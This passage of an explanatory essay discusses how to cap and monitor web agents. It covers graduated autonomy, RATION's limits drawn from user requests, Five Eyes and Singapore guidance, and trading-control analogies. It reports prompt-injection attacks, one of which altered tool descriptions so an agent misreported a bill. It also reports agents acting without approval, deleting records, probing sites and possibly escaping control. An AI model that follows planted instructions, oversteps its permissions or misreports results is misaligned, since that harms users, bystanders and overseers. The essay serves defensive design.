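The payment cap limits the loss if she approves a payment by mistake. A prepaid card holding $200 is better still, because it enforces the cap even if the agent finds a way around the harness. The agent should still have no access to the club's bank password.

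These numbers are starting points. After a few runs, the secretary can compare each allowance with what the agent used and reduce any that are far too high. If the agent keeps reaching a limit, she should be slower to raise it than she would be to reduce a high one, since a hijacked agent would reach it too.

### More freedom for actions that people can undo

The design gives the agent the most freedom where mistakes are easiest to repair. Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, applies this idea, known as graduated autonomy, to agents that manage computer systems. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes agents working on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers. The agent's freedom depends on the type of action and on which copy of the system it would change:

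| Type of action | Development copy | Rehearsal copy | Live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading a log | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal before it takes effect |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to staff | Needs approval |
| Delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

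Most of the idea is in the middle rows, where the operator pairs every tool that changes the live system with one that only proposes the change. The agent can write as many proposals as its budget allows, and each accepted proposal leaves a history that staff can use to reverse it. For the chess club, the agent would draft an enquiry and the secretary would send it.

Podala Narasimha adds budgets for tool calls, changes, model tokens and spending, along with a circuit breaker that hands the problem to a person. The breaker trips after repeated failures or refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the fault that prompted it. For example, an agent might keep restarting a program that is down because of a broken database. Each restart is permitted and reversible, but none of them fixes the fault, so the breaker trips and a person takes over.

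Nobody has tested this framework. The paper works through four attacks in theory and proposes experiments, but reports no measured success rates or costs. Its sample policy also doesn't match its table. The policy lets an agent restart a program on the live system with approval but has no rule allowing restarts anywhere else, so it would block restarts on the development copy, which the table makes automatic. A trial run would probably have exposed this.

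It is also hard to tell from an action's type whether anyone can undo it. In August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), it also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. In the booking system, the removal may have looked like any other edit. A rule that the agent may change only its own user's records would have protected the other customer better than a limit on the number of edits.

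An operator may want to relax the limits as an agent builds a good record. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports official Australian advice that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature. A short record without mistakes provides little confidence or assurance. An agent that makes a mistake in one in ten emails still has about a 4% chance of sending 30 correct ones in a row. To be similarly confident that the error rate is below 1%, the secretary would need to see about 300 correct emails in a row.

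Even 300 would provide little evidence about how the agent handles deliberate attacks unless it had faced some. The record also becomes much less useful when the operator changes the model, the prompt or the tools, so the agent should return to its earlier limits after any of these changes.

### Limits drawn from the user's request

Few people will fill in a table of limits before asking an agent to find a hall, but they often mention limits in passing, such as writing to no more than five places or spending less than $200. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns such remarks into rules that software can enforce. The team works at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser.

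Before a task starts, a language model extracts three kinds of rule from the user's request. The first restricts a value, such as the address that may receive an email. The second limits a single action, such as $200 per transfer, and the third limits a total, such as three emails. The model writes these rules using only the request and the tool descriptions, so a hidden instruction on a web page can't influence them. Ordinary software then checks every tool call and blocks any that would break a rule.

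Users leave much unsaid, so RATION also compares the task with earlier ones of the same kind. It permits only the tools used in those earlier runs, and sets thresholds for model tokens, tool calls, and calls that change data or contact someone. Each threshold is normally the 95th percentile of the earlier runs, so up to one ordinary run in twenty would have exceeded it. When an agent reaches a threshold, the software holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider.

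This second group of limits is much weaker than the first. The threshold rises by half after each intervention so that the software doesn't keep interrupting the same task. A threshold of 20 calls becomes 30, then 45, and passes 400 after the eighth intervention. An agent that kept trying to email the secretary's whole address book could therefore eventually do so if her request had set no limit. For actions that affect strangers, an operator should add a fixed cap or have the harness ask a person.

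Du and colleagues tested RATION on four collections of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions for the agent to find. In DTap, the hardest, attacks succeeded in 38.7% of runs without a defence and 16.5% with RATION. The agent also completed slightly more of its users' tasks under attack, 69.1% with RATION compared with 65.7% without it. In the other three collections, RATION reduced the attack success rate to 1.4% or less.

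The results for another collection, AgentDyn, show what each group of limits contributed:

| Limits in force | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% | 68.3% |
| Values and single actions, from the request | 22.4% | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| The above, plus totals from the request | 9.1% | 63.0% | 65.0% |
| The above, plus the list of usual tools | 5.9% | 63.6% | 70.0% |
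| The above, plus thresholds from earlier runs | 1.4% | 57.3% | 63.3% |

Adding totals cut successful attacks by more than half, which is good evidence that caps can add protection beyond checks on each action. The thresholds from earlier runs stopped most of the remaining attacks but also seem to have prevented some useful work. When the team repeated this comparison in one part of DTap, the thresholds stopped no further attacks.

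The very low rates in AgentDyn and a third collection, AgentDojo, may reveal little about current agents. Du and colleagues used the older GPT-4.1 for those two collections because the newer GPT-5.4 resisted almost every attack without help. The DTap results come from GPT-5.4, and one attack in six still succeeded. The success rate was 4.9% for web browsing but 39.4% for medical tasks.

Attackers who knew about RATION also did better. In DTap's telecom tasks, they could revise each attack over as many as 200 attempts, which raised their success rate from 6.4% to 15.7%. Every successful attack altered a tool's description, and RATION treats those descriptions as trusted. In one attack, the agent looked up a bill of $75.89 and told the user it was $80. No limit on actions could catch this, because the agent made the correct tool call and then misreported the result. Restoring the original descriptions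 before each run reduced the success rate to 1.2%.

Limits also helped when there was no attacker. An undefended agent did something unsafe in ten of 12 tasks where the page the user had asked for was missing, usually by probing other parts of the site. It also did something unsafe in two of 18 tasks where a website refused requests with a 429 code. With RATION, it did nothing unsafe in any of the 30 tasks. The 429 group is too small to prove much, but the missing-page group suggests that an agent can do harm by trying too hard to complete a task, and that a limit on its total activity can interrupt it.

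An operator would also need to know how often the model extracts the wrong limit. Du and colleagues checked the task types the model assigned to 100 requests and found no mistakes, but they don't give an error rate for the limits. If the model twice returns rules in an invalid form, RATION starts the task without any limits from the request. A safer design would show the user the extracted rules and wait for her to confirm them. She could then correct an error, such as "fifty" instead of "five", before the agent sent anything.

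### What governments advise

Security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice on agents in May 2026. The advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk.

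In a summary, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advises organisations to introduce agents in stages and monitor them continuously. According to the guidance, until testing methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and plan by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by the software vendor TinyFish).

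One scenario in the guidance shows why limits need regular review. A company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it launches the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and starts changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's identity. A cap on payments would have limited the loss even though nobody recognised the attacker.

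The guidance also warns about systems that check permissions once at startup and then rely on that result. Caps have the same weakness, because a harness that reads the remaining allowance only at the start of a run would let the agent exceed it many times over.

In further advice published in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that organisations set explicit limits on what an agent may plan and carry out on its own. It also recommended that they be able to see the agent's activity throughout a task, which may require live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to interrupt or halt the agent.

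Singapore's government takes a somewhat more permissive line. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework in January as guidance for organisations that want to use agents. Under the framework, organisations should choose suitable tasks, limit each agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before it starts work, and decide which steps need human approval. The ministry warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. An operator who relaxes limits after a run of good results has to guard against this bias.

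A strict reading of the Five Eyes advice might rule out the payments in the chess club's design, while Singapore's advice would allow them within limits. The two differ less than they seem to, because capping a task is one way to make it low-risk. Paying a deposit with a $200 card is low-risk because the club knows the most it can lose. But no cap would make it low-risk for an agent to handle medical records, since a single leak could harm a patient for years.

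### Should the law fix a ceiling?

Existing advice leaves operators to choose the limits, but they gain from a faster agent and don't bear all the harm it does to other people. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose that regulators instead set legal maximums on an agent's agency, which they describe by how rigidly the agent holds its preferences, how independently of people it works and how persistently it pursues a goal.

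Their method would measure these qualities inside the model using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise each quality from the numbers the model computes while it works. Developers could then adjust those numbers to increase or reduce a quality. Regulators could require tests before release, set lower limits for sensitive uses, and ban developing or using any system above a fixed ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores.

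The best argument for a fixed ceiling is the risk of disaster. If a highly independent agent could escape human control altogether, other people couldn't rely on each company to accept a sensible level of risk, particularly while its competitors were accepting more. A legal ceiling would apply to all companies and would be harder to relax under commercial pressure than a company's own rule.

Nobody has yet shown that the measurement works. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that it needs testing in different settings and on different kinds of agent. Regulators would need access to each model's internals, and developers might learn to lower the score without changing how the agent behaves. A low score also wouldn't limit the harm from a single action. The coding agent that erased PocketOS's database did so with one call, which requires little persistence.

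The case for setting limits by context is that the same agent can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. Boddy and Joseph accept this for ordinary uses, so they propose separate limits for different fields below the overall ceiling. A uniform limit would fit different jobs even less well if a law capped actions directly. A maximum of 50 messages a day would be far too high for a chess club's agent, but would stop a manufacturer's agent from warning thousands of customers about a dangerous product.

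A law can also require every operator to set a limit but let each operator choose the number. Financial regulators already do this for automated trading.

### What automated trading shows

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million because of faulty software. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained an old function that the new instructions accidentally switched on, and it kept sending orders after customers had received all the shares they wanted. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over four million trades in about 45 minutes.

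Knight had warnings and a limit, but neither had any effect. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to any software that could block orders. Staff watched the firm's positions on a screen that didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm.

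Staff tried to stop the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but this made it worse by activating the old function on those servers too. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so finding the right fix ten minutes earlier could have saved roughly $100 million.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers with direct access to an exchange to have systems that block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, as well as orders that appear to be mistakes. Each broker chooses appropriate thresholds, but its systems must block an order before it reaches the exchange. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule. A legal duty to have limits evidently doesn't guarantee that a firm connects them to systems that enforce them, so a similar duty for web agents would need inspections or tests.

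The European Union's detailed rules for trading algorithms, which have applied since January 2018, correspond closely to the three controls for agents:

| EU rule for trading firms | Equivalent for a web agent |
|---|---|
| A maximum number of messages to an exchange | A rate limit |
| A limit on how often an algorithm may repeat a strategy, after which a member of staff must switch it back on | An interaction cap |
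| Live monitoring, with alerts within five seconds of the event | Observable state and a short detection delay |
| A kill function that can cancel all outstanding orders at once | A stop that also empties the queue |

A mistake at Citigroup in London in May 2022 partly tested controls like these. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm designed to sell shares gradually over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

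The blocks were too loose, since they let through more than three thousand times the intended amount. The gradual selling did more to contain the damage, because it acted as a rate limit and gave the trader time to cancel the order before 1% of what had passed the blocks reached the market. The regulator also found that the trader could dismiss a warning without reading all of it, much as users of coding agents approve requests they have barely looked at.

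Trading is only partly comparable to the web. Every share has a price, so a trading firm can add up its exposure and compare it with a threshold in dollars. There is no such unit for the harm the secretary does by making a false claim about a charity or wasting a stranger's afternoon. Orders also reach an exchange through a licensed broker in a standard format, so regulators can require the broker to count them. An agent can contact any website or mailbox directly, so there is no single point where all its messages can be counted.

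Knight also bore most of its own loss, and the accident nearly destroyed the firm. That risk gives traders a strong reason to take limits seriously, whereas the operator of a web agent may never hear from the people the agent bothered. A trading firm can also usually sell shares it bought by mistake, even if at a loss, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent.

Web agents are easier to limit than trading firms in one respect, though. A trading firm can lose money if its orders arrive a fraction of a second late, so every check risks a loss. Most messages and bookings can wait ten minutes without harm, so an operator who accepts that delay can set far stricter limits than a trading firm could.
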